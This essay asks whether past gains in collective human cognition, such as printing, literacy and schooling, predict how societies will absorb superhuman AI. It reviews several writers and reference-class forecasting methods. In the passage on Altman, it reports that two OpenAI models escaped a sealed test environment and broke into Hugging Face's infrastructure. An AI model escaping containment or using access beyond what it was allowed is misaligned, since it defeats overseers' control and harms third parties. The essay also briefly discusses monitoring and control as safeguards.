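# Are past gains in collective human cognition a fair reference class for superhuman AI?

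## The argument from past gains, and who makes it

Over the past five centuries, human societies became much better at thinking. Literacy and schooling spread, the number of researchers grew along with the population, and average IQ scores rose from one generation to the next during the twentieth century. Some writers argue that because societies have absorbed large gains in cognitive capability before, they can probably absorb artificial intelligence that thinks better than people do. The strength of this argument depends on whether the past gains and the new one are the same sort of thing.

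Forecasters would call these past gains a reference class, meaning a set of past cases whose outcomes they use to predict a new case that seems to resemble them. An insurer uses one when it sets a nineteen-year-old's premium from the accident records of other teenage drivers. Here the class consists of rises in collective cognition, which is what a society can work out and achieve through its people, knowledge, tools and institutions together. Collective cognition in this sense can rise without any change in individual brains. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart*, use the term "collective brain" for much the same thing, and credit political, legal and scientific institutions with processing information and improving decisions.

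Superhuman AI means AI that outperforms the best humans across most cognitive work, whether as one system or many. No system does that yet, but in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproved since 1859, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The same month, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents now finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but fail three quarters of the harder tasks, which involve writing inference code (the software that runs a trained model).

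A society absorbs a new capability smoothly if it meets three standards in the process: its people keep control of their future, the change causes no mass violence, and the benefits spread. A society can meet some of these standards and fail others. For example, a country could share the gains of a new technology widely and still fight a civil war over the ideas it carried, and a peaceful, prosperous population could lose its say over what happens next.

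With those terms in place, the argument runs like this:

1. Collective cognition rose greatly over the past five centuries.
2. Societies absorbed the rise smoothly.
3. Superhuman AI would be another rise of the same kind.
4. So societies will probably absorb superhuman AI smoothly.

The argument depends most on its second premise, that past gains went smoothly. Without it, the argument claims only that AI continues an old trend, which could be true even if that trend was painful to live through. Yet nearly all the writers who might be cited for the whole argument defend its claims about growth and continuity, and either don't address the claim about smoothness or deny it.

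### Altman's version

The fullest version of the argument comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. At Stanford in 2024, an audience member asked him whether the prospect of making something smarter than any human scared him. He said of course it did, and that it would be a bad sign if it didn't. In the rest of his answer, recorded in Stanford eCorner's *Smart AI and Society* (2024), he argued that people today are dramatically more capable than their great-great-grandparents, with almost no biological change, because they draw on knowledge and tools that earlier people built. He said society is already "an AGI as far as you can tell" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can). Smarter machines would add to that knowledge and those tools, he said, and he expected the result to be far more good than bad. He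 made the same point, that the gains came from infrastructure rather than genes, in an essay that September, which is quoted in Maginative's *Conviction and the Path to The Intelligence Age*.

Altman added the premise about smoothness a year later, in *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that, if history is any guide, people will find new things to do and "assimilate new tools quickly". His one example is the change in jobs after the Industrial Revolution. He also described technological progress as a single exponential curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind.

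One example about jobs is weak support, because it has some bearing on whether benefits spread but none on control or violence. Altman's forecast also depends on two conditions. First, somebody has to solve the alignment problem, which is to make AI systems reliably act on what people collectively want over the long term. Then the world has to make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without letting any person, company or country hold too much of it. Solving alignment is a large part of keeping people in control, and wide access is a large part of spreading the benefits. So he predicts that society will cope if somebody first secures two of the three things that coping consists of, which means his forecast relies on history much less than his appeal to it suggests.

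Altman's public position has since moved further from the simple argument. *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he still expected the singularity, the point at which AI starts to remake human life, to be "hugely positive". Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI platform. On 30 November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people, and raise those limits only after proof of adequate safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes their statement, in which they wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They did not say where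 the first limit should be or who would check that labs respect it. Still, they would have little reason to make such a proposal if they thought the precedent of schools and printing presses settled the question of control.

### Power between brains

Altman's scaffolding is a popular version of an idea that others have developed more carefully, that human power comes from what people build up together and only in small part from the individual brain. If that is right, a machine with a better "brain" is less novel than it looks.

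In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding (2020) uses this idea against the common analogy that AI will stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees. He grants that humans beat chimps at many cognitive tasks, but notes that chimps have better working memory. According to research he cites, individual humans stand out because they learn language, learn from one another and cooperate. Those traits led to two leaps: symbolic language, and technology that each generation improves on. Both leaps went from nothing to something, so they can happen only once, and later improvements, however large, add to what already exists. Both also happened mostly between early and modern humans, through a cultural process that took thousands of years. Crediting the human leap to brains alone therefore leads people to expect too much from an improved brain in one machine. Vinding thinks it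 unlikely that a single AI would suddenly pull ahead of everyone else.

His other evidence comes from chess, where the Elo system rates players by their results. An early beginner rates around 300, Magnus Carlsen's record is 2882, and estimates put the best possible machine at about 3600. Computers took more than four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to get from beating novices to beating Garry Kasparov in 1997. So the human range is wide, and the room above it, some 700 points, is fairly narrow. But under the Elo formula, a player 700 points behind can expect a score of 1/(1 + 10^(700/400)), or under 2 points in every 100 games, which means losing nearly every game.

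Vinding's later piece *When Machines Improve Machines* borrows an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel's engineers and computers design faster chips, which go into the computers that help design the next ones, and this loop has produced growth without a runaway explosion. Naam argues that superhuman intelligences already exist in the form of people working together with software and shared stores of knowledge. Vinding adds that even a million times as many agents writing software would soon run short of hardware and energy, so whether intelligence can explode depends on whether the economy can. He acknowledges that the world economy's growth rate has jumped before.

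All of this supports continuity, and some of it supports gradualness. Very little of it bears on whether a broad rise in machine capability would go well, and Vinding says explicitly that he is not arguing for complacency. The argument also attributes humans' lead over chimps to accumulated culture and cooperation in large numbers, which is awkward for it because AI can already draw on both to a considerable degree. Large language models (LLMs, systems that learn to produce text from huge amounts of it) start from the written culture that chimps never had. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes them as the accumulated output of human social thinking in computational form. It also describes agents that copy themselves, hand subtasks to the copies and recombine the results.

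These three authors take that as a reason to see AI as the latest in a series of "intelligence explosions". They hold that each earlier one created a new social unit of thinking without changing individual hardware. Primate intelligence rose with the size of the group. Language let knowledge accumulate across generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy then moved social intelligence into institutions. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who ran a grain accounting system without understanding what it did for the economy; the system was functionally more intelligent than the scribe. They find something similar inside DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that reason at length before they answer. Both simulate a debate among several perspectives, and researchers showed, by amplifying the debate, that it is partly responsible for the models' accuracy on hard problems.

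Evans and colleagues argue that collective cognition has grown and that AI belongs in the same sequence, but they do not say the earlier explosions went smoothly. They call their own vision "neither utopian nor dystopian". They want digital equivalents of courts and markets, and AI auditors that serve opposing interests, such as a labour department's system that inspects companies' hiring algorithms. Humans would stay in the loop through these institutions, which people mostly have yet to build.

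The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by trying to do without the word "intelligence". In their essay on AI as a "normal technology" for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that power, the ability to modify one's environment, is what matters. Modern humans differ little from their ancestors biologically but are far more powerful because of their knowledge and tools. In that sense they are already "superintelligent" compared with pre-technological humans.

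The redefinition leads Narayanan and Kapoor to a different approach to safety. They argue that growing capability becomes dangerous when it gives AI systems power and people lose control as a result. Many writers on superintelligence see little hope of stopping capable systems from gaining power, so they try to give powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep systems from accumulating power, through auditing, monitoring, fail-safes and tight limits on what a system may access. They think this is feasible because they doubt that AI will do meaningfully better than people assisted by AI, outside a few areas such as chess. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interest. If either prediction fails, their case that control is easy will be somewhat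 weaker.

Narayanan and Kapoor come closer to the argument's conclusion than Vinding or Evans, since they expect people and organisations to stay in charge while AI spreads slowly. But their view fits badly with the premise that superhuman AI would be another gain like those of the past. They consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent, so they are largely predicting that it will not arise in the form others fear, and they say they do not know what comes after the world they describe. They also leave out military AI, an obvious source of mass violence. They expect the usual drawbacks of technology under capitalism, including inequality, and they describe how competition eroded safety in garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mines and early aviation until regulation made companies bear the costs.

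### Whether the past was smooth

The economist Robin Hanson makes the boldest case for continuity, though the growth he describes is far from smooth. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that, barring disaster or a deliberate effort to prevent it, there would be an AI within centuries as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Hanson replied that this conclusion needs no special argument, because human capacities, including mental ones, have grown throughout history. IQ scores in rich nations rose about three points a decade for roughly a century, and machines improved even faster. For curing diseases or ending poverty, he argued, what matters is what a civilisation can do in total, with all its tools. By that measure, we already surpass the people of a hundred thousand years ago at many mental tasks by as much as they surpassed a mouse. He concluded that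 superintelligence will arrive if this trend continues for a few centuries, or sooner if growth speeds up again as it did with farming and industry.

Chalmers worried that superhuman AI systems might compete with people for things of value, or act on values that people do not share. Hanson sees both as ordinary conflicts between generations. The old and the young compete for resources, and the old want the young to stay loyal to their clans, religions and customs, but the young often do not. Hanson counts future AI as a younger generation of humanity's descendants because much of its design and content will come from humans. As a remedy, he proposes strong legal enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts. The old could then save for when they are weak and pay the young to preserve what the old care about. The young would hesitate to break these contracts because their own social order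 depends on them.

Hanson writes that new generations might, in the extreme, exterminate old ones, and he notes that natural empathy has not stopped people from killing infants, the elderly and non-kin in severe shortages. He thinks most ancestors of a few centuries ago would dislike many of the ways their descendants' loyalties have changed. By his own account, then, past generations handed control of the future to their descendants. This was presumably bearable because the heirs were their own children, whom they had raised and who took over gradually as the parents weakened. Calling AI systems "descendants" suggests that the same reassurance applies to them without showing that it does.

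Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, accept the comparison with history and emphasise its shocks. In a 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat AI as a social technology, a systematic means of reorganising relations among people, like markets, bureaucracies and democracy. All of these work by simplifying. A price or a census category leaves out most of the detail about a complicated society to give a summary that millions of strangers can act on, and an LLM does something similar to the text it learned from. With such tools, people become what the economic historian Brad DeLong calls an "anthology intelligence", able to put accumulated knowledge to coordinated use. Farrell and Shalizi therefore agree that collective cognition rose, and they place AI in the same series, which they think began with the Industrial Revolution two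 centuries ago and call the Singularity.

They dispute that it went smoothly. They write of "enormous shocks" and of systems that look monstrous to people on the losing side of the power relations those systems create. In nineteenth-century Chicago, standard grades of grain let buyers trade crops they had never inspected. But the grades also let the owners of grain elevators mix in just enough good grain to sell poor grain at a better grade, at the expense of the farmers who had supplied it. The harm was far worse in Mao's China, where provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and over 30 million people starved.

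Print has a similar record. In an earlier article for the journal *Science*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, give advances in printing an important part in both the Enlightenment and the French Revolution. They add that the institutions which tempered past technologies, such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for finance, did not emerge on their own; people inside and outside the industries had to work for them over a long time. (James Evans, who also wrote the paper on intelligence explosions, is one of the authors of this article, so the line between the two groups is thinner than it may seem.)

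These examples weaken the claim of smooth absorption, but they do not establish the opposite. Farrell and Shalizi chose them to illustrate a mechanism, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a gain in collective cognition ends badly. Farrell and Shalizi also decline to predict what AI will do. They think it is a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making, so they would object to talk of superhuman AI from either side. But they do shift the burden of proof to anyone who claims that absorption was smooth, who must now show it for each historical case.

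### Five questions for every case

Hanson ended his reply to Chalmers by asking what might make conflict with AI different from conflict between human generations, and he supplied some candidates himself. More generations might be alive at once, and further apart in ability. People might copy minds directly, instead of growing each from a baby's, and might write values down explicitly. He thought the last two could even help, by keeping new minds closer to the values of old ones. All of these are facts about how a gain arrives, and most of them have a counterpart in the history of reading, schooling or research. A fair comparison therefore asks the same five questions of each historical case and of AI:

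1. **How large was the gain?** Literacy rates and test scores come in different units, so the answer has to say what people could do afterwards that they could not do before.
2. **How fast did it come?** People needed time to devise libel law and deposit insurance, and a quick gain would give them less of it.
3. **Who held it?** A skill that spreads through a population shifts power differently from one that a few owners control, or one that resides in the machines themselves.
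4. **How did it pass from one mind to the next?** A teacher needs years to bring on a pupil and never produces a duplicate, whereas a software agent can split into two.
5. **What did it disrupt?** Here the three standards apply: whether people kept control of their future, whether mass violence followed from the change, and how far the benefits spread.

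## How forecasters choose a reference class

Those five questions describe a case. To decide which cases belong in the comparison, forecasters use a method that grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in the 1970s. Kahneman explained it with a failure of his own, which *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells. He had joined a team of academics and teachers writing a curriculum in a new subject for Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down how many months the work would take, and the answers ran from 18 to 30. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert to think of similar teams at the same stage. The expert admitted that about 40% of them had given up, and he could not think of any that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He also thought his own team was slightly below average. The team carried on and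 finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

The expert already knew all of this when he wrote down his first estimate. He had taken the inside view, which means forecasting from the details of the case, such as the plan, the resources and the likely obstacles. The question about other teams prompted him to take the outside view, which means forecasting from the outcomes of similar past cases. People seldom do this unprompted. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, describe a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique and to neglect the statistics of the past.

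Detailed plans mislead people partly because small risks add up. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no workers strike and the weather holds. Planners discount each setback because it is unlikely, but if ten independent setbacks each have a 7% chance of happening, more than half of all projects will have at least one. An estimate based on how long similar buildings usually take already includes the delays from such setbacks.

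### From a class to a forecast

Kahneman and Tversky turned this idea into a procedure in *Intuitive Prediction*, a 1977 report for the US Defense Department that they published as a paper in 1979. Their example is a publisher forecasting the sales of a new book.

1. Choose a reference class whose outcomes are known. The publisher could use the author's earlier books, books on the same topic or hardcover novels in general. The author's own books are the most natural comparison, but there are few of them and the new one may fall outside their range. Novels in general offer plenty of data about very different books.
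2. Estimate the average outcome in the class and how widely outcomes vary. Suppose the average is 4,000 copies.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from what is special about this case. The publisher likes the manuscript and guesses 12,000.
4. Estimate how well such guesses predict outcomes, ideally as the correlation between past guesses and past results. Without records, the publisher can ask how often she would correctly pick the better seller of two manuscripts. If her success rate is *p*, then 2*p* − 1 is a rough substitute for the correlation: 0 if she is only guessing and 1 if she is always right. A success rate of 80% gives 0.6.
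5. Move the guess towards the class average accordingly. The forecast becomes 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies.

A publisher with no skill at judging manuscripts should forecast 4,000 for every book. Modest skill barely narrows the range of likely outcomes. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for one book is √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for its class, where ρ is the correlation from step 4. A correlation of 0.4 makes the range only 8% narrower. People usually give ranges that are far too narrow. When they set limits that they are 98% sure of, the true value typically falls outside them more than a quarter of the time.

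This is the best case for relying on history to forecast AI. Nobody has a record of successful predictions about superhuman AI, so a forecaster who trusts the procedure would shrink any detailed prediction about it, hopeful or frightening, most of the way back to the average of past gains. But the correction only accounts for uncertainty in the guess of 12,000. If the publisher has classed a cookbook as a novel, she can't tell from the formula that 4,000 is the wrong number to shrink towards.

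Kahneman and Tversky cautioned that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure, and that many problems are "essentially unique", with little or no relevant data about similar cases. Their examples were the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 and the date of an effective cure for leukaemia. They said an expert has to rely entirely on the facts of the case for such questions.

They also suggested that forecasters can make some apparently unique cases comparable by changing the quantity they forecast. The costs of developing two unrelated products have little in common, but forecasters can compare the percentages by which they exceed their budgets, because unrealistic planning is much the same everywhere. A similar change might help with AI. Superhuman AI has no precedent, but there have been several large gains in collective cognition, so forecasters could ask how often such gains led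 to mass violence. This works only if the same causes lead to violence in the old cases and the new one.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies why large construction projects go wrong, reduced the method to three steps. The forecaster identifies a class of past projects that is broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. Rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% and roads 20.4%, and the forecasts did not become more accurate over 70 years. Flyvbjerg attributes the consistent underestimates to optimism and to promoters who deliberately understate costs to win approval. If poor data and models were to blame, the errors would scatter around zero and shrink as methods improved. In 2004 the British government adopted his approach for large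 transport projects.

Even in this favourable setting, *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes choosing a class as both art and science, and finding good projects with valid data as the hardest part. Flyvbjerg also acknowledges that the outside view may miss extreme outcomes without precedent, and that choosing a class is harder for unfamiliar technologies. He thinks the method still suits most projects because they are new only to the people in charge. A city building its first metro can look at other cities' metros, but superhuman AI would be new to everyone.

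### One event, many classes

Suppose a forecaster in 2020 wanted to estimate the probability that Kim Jong Un, then about 37, would survive the next few years. In *Multitudinous outside views*, David Manheim, a superforecaster (a title for the top performers in forecasting tournaments), considers several reference classes. Kim was a North Korean man, and male life expectancy there was 68. His father had lived to 70 and his grandfather to 82. More relevantly, he was a dictator, and specifically the dictator of a small country. Kim is the only member of the most precise class, dictators of small nuclear powers who knew that Libya's Muammar Gaddafi had given up his nuclear programme and later been killed.

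Any event belongs to many classes with different base rates (how often the outcome occurred among their members), and nothing about the event settles which class to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For a forecast about Kim Jong Un, that rules out North Korean men in general if there are good figures for dictators, and it rules out the class containing only Kim. But the rule often leaves more than one candidate. "Heirs in a ruling family" and "leaders of nuclear powers" are both fairly narrow, neither contains the other, and they could easily have different base rates. The rule also doesn't specify how many cases make statistics reliable. This matters for forecasts about superhuman AI because there have been few rises in collective cognition, and narrowing the class to those that took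 less than a decade, or that happened mainly inside machines, soon leaves no cases.

Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that versions of the problem arise in the classical, logical and propensity theories of probability, as well as in the theory that probabilities are frequencies. He also finds a version in the subjectivist theory, on which probabilities are degrees of belief. Some variants avoid the problem, but in his view they do so by placing so few constraints on belief that they give people little guidance about what to expect. So a forecaster who says "my probability is just my own judgement" still has to decide which past cases should inform that judgement.

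*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently minimise the reference class problem when someone makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. An insurer that sets a million premiums can test whether sorting drivers by age works better than sorting them by postcode. The transition to superhuman AI would probably happen only once, so no one can test reference classes for it in this way.

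### How the method has done in tests

*Structured analogies for forecasting*, by Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong (2007), reports one of the more relevant tests, because it used conflicts between people instead of construction projects. Experts predicted the decisions made in eight conflicts. Without help, they were right 32% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 28% of the time, according to INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, which reports on a companion study. In a procedure that Green and Armstrong call structured analogies, experts listed as many similar conflicts as they could, rated how similar each was to the target, and matched its outcome to one of the target's possible outcomes. An administrator then turned the ratings into a forecast, so that the experts could not bias this last step towards a conclusion they favoured. These forecasts were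 right 46% of the time.

The figure rose to 60% among experts who thought of at least two analogies on their own and had direct experience of the closest one. People with relevant experience might have done better under any method, which may explain part of the increase. The experience condition is also hard to meet for AI, since no one alive has direct experience of an analogy like the spread of printing.

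*Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) found that private-equity investors did better with a reference class than with a few analogies they already knew. In a second study, a method that combines reference classes with judgements of how similar each past case is to the new one predicted film revenues better than regression models. So a forecaster need not treat every member of a class alike.

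McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* illustrates how far most practice is from this. A private-equity team expected a return of about 50% on an investment, more than double the return on the most similar deals. The head of a major film studio said he usually based a revenue forecast on one earlier film and had never used more than two. The article also cites research in which using the correct reference class cut estimation errors by 70%, though that gain depends on identifying the correct class.

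McKinsey Quarterly argues that even ground-breaking innovations have a reference class. Its example is EMI, the Beatles' record company, which developed the CT scanner in the 1970s, took about five years to bring it to market, and lost out to rivals with established sales networks. The scanner was new, but other small entrants had been in EMI's position, with a good product and no distribution. This suggests that parts of the AI transition, such as how quickly companies adopt new tools, could have good precedents even if the whole does not.

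In forecasting tournaments on world politics, participants who took a short course in forecasting, which covered reference classes among other techniques, made more accurate predictions than those who did not. Because the course taught the techniques together, the improvement doesn't show how much reference classes contributed.

All of these tests concern films, investments, strikes or elections, which come in large numbers and have known outcomes. Researchers could score the forecasts within a few years at most, and often had a known bias to correct, such as planners' optimism. Forecasts of superhuman AI have neither advantage. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that even the narrower field of predicting when artificial general intelligence will arrive lacks past predictions with known outcomes that could show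 whose methods work. Predictions of what happens to society afterwards are even harder to test. The experiments are a good reason to look at history before trusting a detailed story about AI, but they don't show how much weight to give a handful of loosely similar episodes.

### Reference class tennis

People who write about AI have argued for well over a decade about which reference class to use. On the forum LessWrong, a user called taw grouped belief in the singularity with other beliefs that a new world is coming, good or evil, and claimed that none had come true. Robin Hanson instead used the rare jumps in the rate of growth. By his figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, and the population of farmers doubled every 860 years. The industrial economy now doubles roughly every 15 years. Extrapolating from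 these jumps, he expected the next one to bring a doubling time of one or two weeks.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of superhuman AI, called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis" in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. To show how easy it is to propose a class, he suggested that self-improving AI could be grouped with the origin of life and the shift from evolution to human design. Expecting things to go on roughly as before would then look absurdly conservative. Each class gives a different forecast, and nobody can tell which is right until it is too late for the forecast to be useful.

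Yudkowsky accepts that the outside view works where psychologists have tested it. In one study he describes, Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished 1 day before, as they said they usually did. In another, people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and the others expected to finish 4 days before. Both groups finished about 3 days before. He compares such cases to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. The past essays resemble the next one as closely as they resemble each other, and much the same forces determine when each gets finished.

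He complains that people cite these experiments as authority for very different kinds of comparison. An earlier post, *The Outside View's Domain*, mocks this with an imaginary dialogue. Plato argues that sleep comes from waking and waking from sleep, so life and death must work the same way. His companion objects that the two cases are different, and Plato accuses him of ignoring the research that supports the outside view.

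Hanson replied in the comments on Yudkowsky's post that he had spent years engaging with the detailed arguments about AI, so it was unfair to accuse him of trying to end the conversation. He sees inside and outside views as two ends of a continuum. Outside views rely on surface features that are widely known to be useful, and inside views rely on more internal concepts and longer chains of inference. Either can be well or badly grounded. Hanson wants each side to say what its concepts leave out, why that is acceptable, and how they have performed when others used them. He would apply this to "intelligence" and "self-improving", which Yudkowsky's argument depends on. Yudkowsky had no problem with this version, but he objected to the suggestion, in an earlier post of Hanson's, that people who think AI is an exception are making excuses.

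Hanson's remedy seems right to me about what a reference class is for, but it gives the class a more modest role than the argument from past gains requires. Citing the spread of literacy only starts a discussion about AI. If a critic points out that AI systems, unlike literate people, can be copied, the person citing literacy has to explain why copying doesn't matter rather than repeat that literacy went well.

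The two also disagreed about what to expect from contact with aliens. Hanson thought past contacts were the obvious guide. Yudkowsky asked why we shouldn't use the trend in those contacts instead. He thought the trend could equally well be that contacts grow more peaceful as technology advances, which would predict very peaceful aliens. He suspects that in cases like this people look for a reference class that supports what they already believe, then present the result as neutral statistics.

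People now use "outside view" loosely, to mean extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several models, or distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. Experiments support few of these uses. Some forecasters would therefore drop the term and name the specific method each time, which at least prompts people to ask which class someone has chosen and why. Others would keep the term but say "an" outside view, since there is always more than one.

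Manheim takes that last point furthest, arguing that a reference class always comes from a model of the world. A demographer and a political scientist, he argues, will place Kim Jong Un in different classes because they have different ideas about what kills people like him. He advises consulting several classes but doubts that clever weighting can replace an understanding of causes. In one tournament, some superforecasters modeled asset prices from historical data. Manheim used the forecasts implied by option prices, which already reflect what traders know, and scored far better on those questions.

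### Five conditions for a usable class

If every class depends on a model, no rule will pick the right one automatically. It is still possible to rule out bad ones. A class that can support a probability for superhuman AI should meet five conditions:

1. The forecaster fixes the class before looking at outcomes. Everyone already knows roughly how printing and schooling turned out, so a strict version of this is impossible here. The practical substitute is to state a rule for membership, such as "every large rise in collective cognition", and then accept every case that fits, including the unwelcome ones.

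2. The members share the causes that drive the outcome. If societies kept control of their future because the people who gained new abilities were members of those societies, then the record is informative about gains that people hold. It says much less about gains that machines hold, however similar the two look in other ways.

3. The new case is no further from the members than they are from each other. This is Yudkowsky's barrel. A comparison that fails here is an analogy, which can suggest what might happen but cannot supply a probability.

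4. There are enough independent members. McKinsey Quarterly describes how Kalev Sepp, a former US special-forces officer, assembled 53 past counterinsurgencies to inform strategy in Iraq. The argument from past gains has about four cases. Even if a third of such gains went badly, four independent ones would all go well about 20% of the time, since (2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.2. And the four are probably not independent, because literate societies found it easier to build schools, and schools trained the researchers.

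5. Failures had a chance to enter the record. When they did not, the survivors make success look more common than it was, an error known as survivorship bias. Had Kahneman's expert counted only the curricula that reached schools, he would have remembered the delays and missed the 40% of teams that gave up. For the worst outcomes, the bias is total. If an earlier gain in cognition had ended humanity, nobody would be here to include it, so the absence of such a case from history is very weak evidence that the risk was low.

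## Printing and the spread of literacy

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450, centuries after the first printers in East Asia. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) counts 205 European cities with presses by 1500. Over the same fifty years the price of books fell by two-thirds, or a little over 2% a year. Between 1500 and 1800 the technology hardly changed, and Dutch book prices only halved.

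As books became cheaper, many more were produced. Fourie's *What is an Incunabulum?* puts output at about 20 million volumes in the first fifty years of printing and almost 200 million in the next hundred, though the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein put the first figure nearer 8 million. In 1550 alone, western Europe produced some 3 million books, more than all the manuscripts produced in the fourteenth century, according to an estimate quoted by Our World in Data. But book production was already growing before Gutenberg. In *Charting the “Rise of the West”*, Buringh and Van Zanden (2009) estimate that it grew by around 1% a year on average across the medieval and early modern centuries, and say that universities and lay readers were driving demand in the later Middle Ages.

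It is harder to say how many people could read, because nobody ran surveys. One method is to count how many people signed marriage registers, wills and loyalty oaths rather than making a mark. By this measure about 30% of Englishmen and 10% of Englishwomen were literate in the 1640s, and two-thirds of men and half of women by 1840. In France the figures were 29% of men and 14% of women in the late 1680s, and 47% and 27% a century later. Children usually learned to read before they could write, so some people who made a mark could probably read.

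Buringh and Van Zanden estimated literacy further back in time from the number of books consumed per person, a method summarised in Baselight's *Charting The “Rise Of The West”*. They adjusted for people buying more books when books get cheaper, assuming an elasticity of demand of 1.4, so that a 1% fall in price leads each reader to buy about 1.4% more. If the price falls to a third, each reader buys 3^1.4, or about 4.7, times as many books. If purchases per head of population rise tenfold over the same period, the share of people who read must roughly double. With an elasticity of 1, that share would more than triple, so the estimate depends heavily on the elasticity, which comes from modern book buyers.

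The method puts literacy in western Europe at about 12% in the late fifteenth century, 18% in the sixteenth, 25% in the seventeenth and 31% in the eighteenth. For seventeenth-century Britain it gives 53%, more than twice the estimate based on signatures from the 1640s. The upward trend is much more reliable than any single figure. Outside Europe the rise came later. Around 12% of the world's adults could read in 1820, and fewer than six in ten could in 1950. Nearly nine in ten can today, mostly because of compulsory schooling.

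### What readers could do with print

Thomas Platter, who was born in 1499 and later became a schoolmaster and printer, described a school where nine teachers lectured in one room at the same time. None of the pupils had a printed book. The teachers had to dictate each text before they could explain it, and the pupils went home with thick volumes of notes. A pupil with a printed copy could skip the dictation and later look up whatever he had forgotten.

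Print also made mistakes easier to find. Every handwritten copy had its own errors, so a scholar who spotted one could not tell whether other copies had it, whereas readers of a printed edition all had the same page. Abraham Ortelius, who published a world atlas in 1570, asked readers to send him corrections and used them in later editions. Print also let people who would never meet work from the same text. As early as 1474 the monk Werner Rolewinck, in a passage quoted by the economics site VoxEU, marvelled that works few students could have consulted even in Paris were now scattered among all nations.

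Printers produced hundreds of business manuals between 1480 and 1550, some with tables of interest, tariffs and transport costs. A merchant could use these tables to find the interest on a loan without being any better at arithmetic.

Printing could spread mistakes just as efficiently as accurate text. A Bible printed in London in 1631 left the word "not" out of the commandment against adultery throughout the print run. Farrell and colleagues list professional editing and peer review among the institutions that tempered print as a social technology, but these took a long time to develop. The first scientific journals appeared in 1665, more than two centuries after Gutenberg.

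Readers gained the new ability, and at first they were mainly merchants, lawyers, officials, doctors and other townspeople. Neither guilds nor governments restricted entry to printing in the early decades, so almost anyone could become a printer if they could afford the equipment, which cost as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years. A press could turn out a thousand identical copies of a book, but each person who wanted to use a copy still had to be taught to read, which took months or years.

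### Cities with early presses

Economists who looked for an effect of printing on national productivity or income per head found none. Dittmar looked instead at the growth of cities, which he treats as a sign of prosperity. Deaths outnumbered births in the cities of the time, so a city grew only if it attracted migrants. He compared cities that had a press by 1500 with cities that did not, adjusting for size, ports, rivers, universities, political status and other influences on growth.

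Between 1400 and 1500, cities with early presses grew at about the same rate as cities without them. By 1600, the cities with early presses were about 21% larger than they would have been if they had grown like the others. If none of this extra growth came at the expense of cities without presses, printing accounts for 18% of European city growth in the sixteenth century.

Printers might have chosen towns that were about to boom. To deal with this, Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz. Casting type required a precise alloy of lead, tin and antimony, which was a trade secret, and the first known published instructions date from 1540. Nearly all the early printers were Germans, and most had trained under Gutenberg, his partners or their former apprentices. They moved outward from Mainz, so nearby towns were more likely to get a press. If being near Mainz helped a town grow only by bringing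 it a printer, distance works a little like a lottery for presses. Dividing the extra growth of nearer towns by their extra chance of having a press then gives the effect of the press.

This method gives a much larger effect, about 78%, but the estimate is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval implied by Dittmar's standard error runs from about 1% to more than 200%. As a check, he repeated the analysis with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and found no statistically significant effect for any of them.

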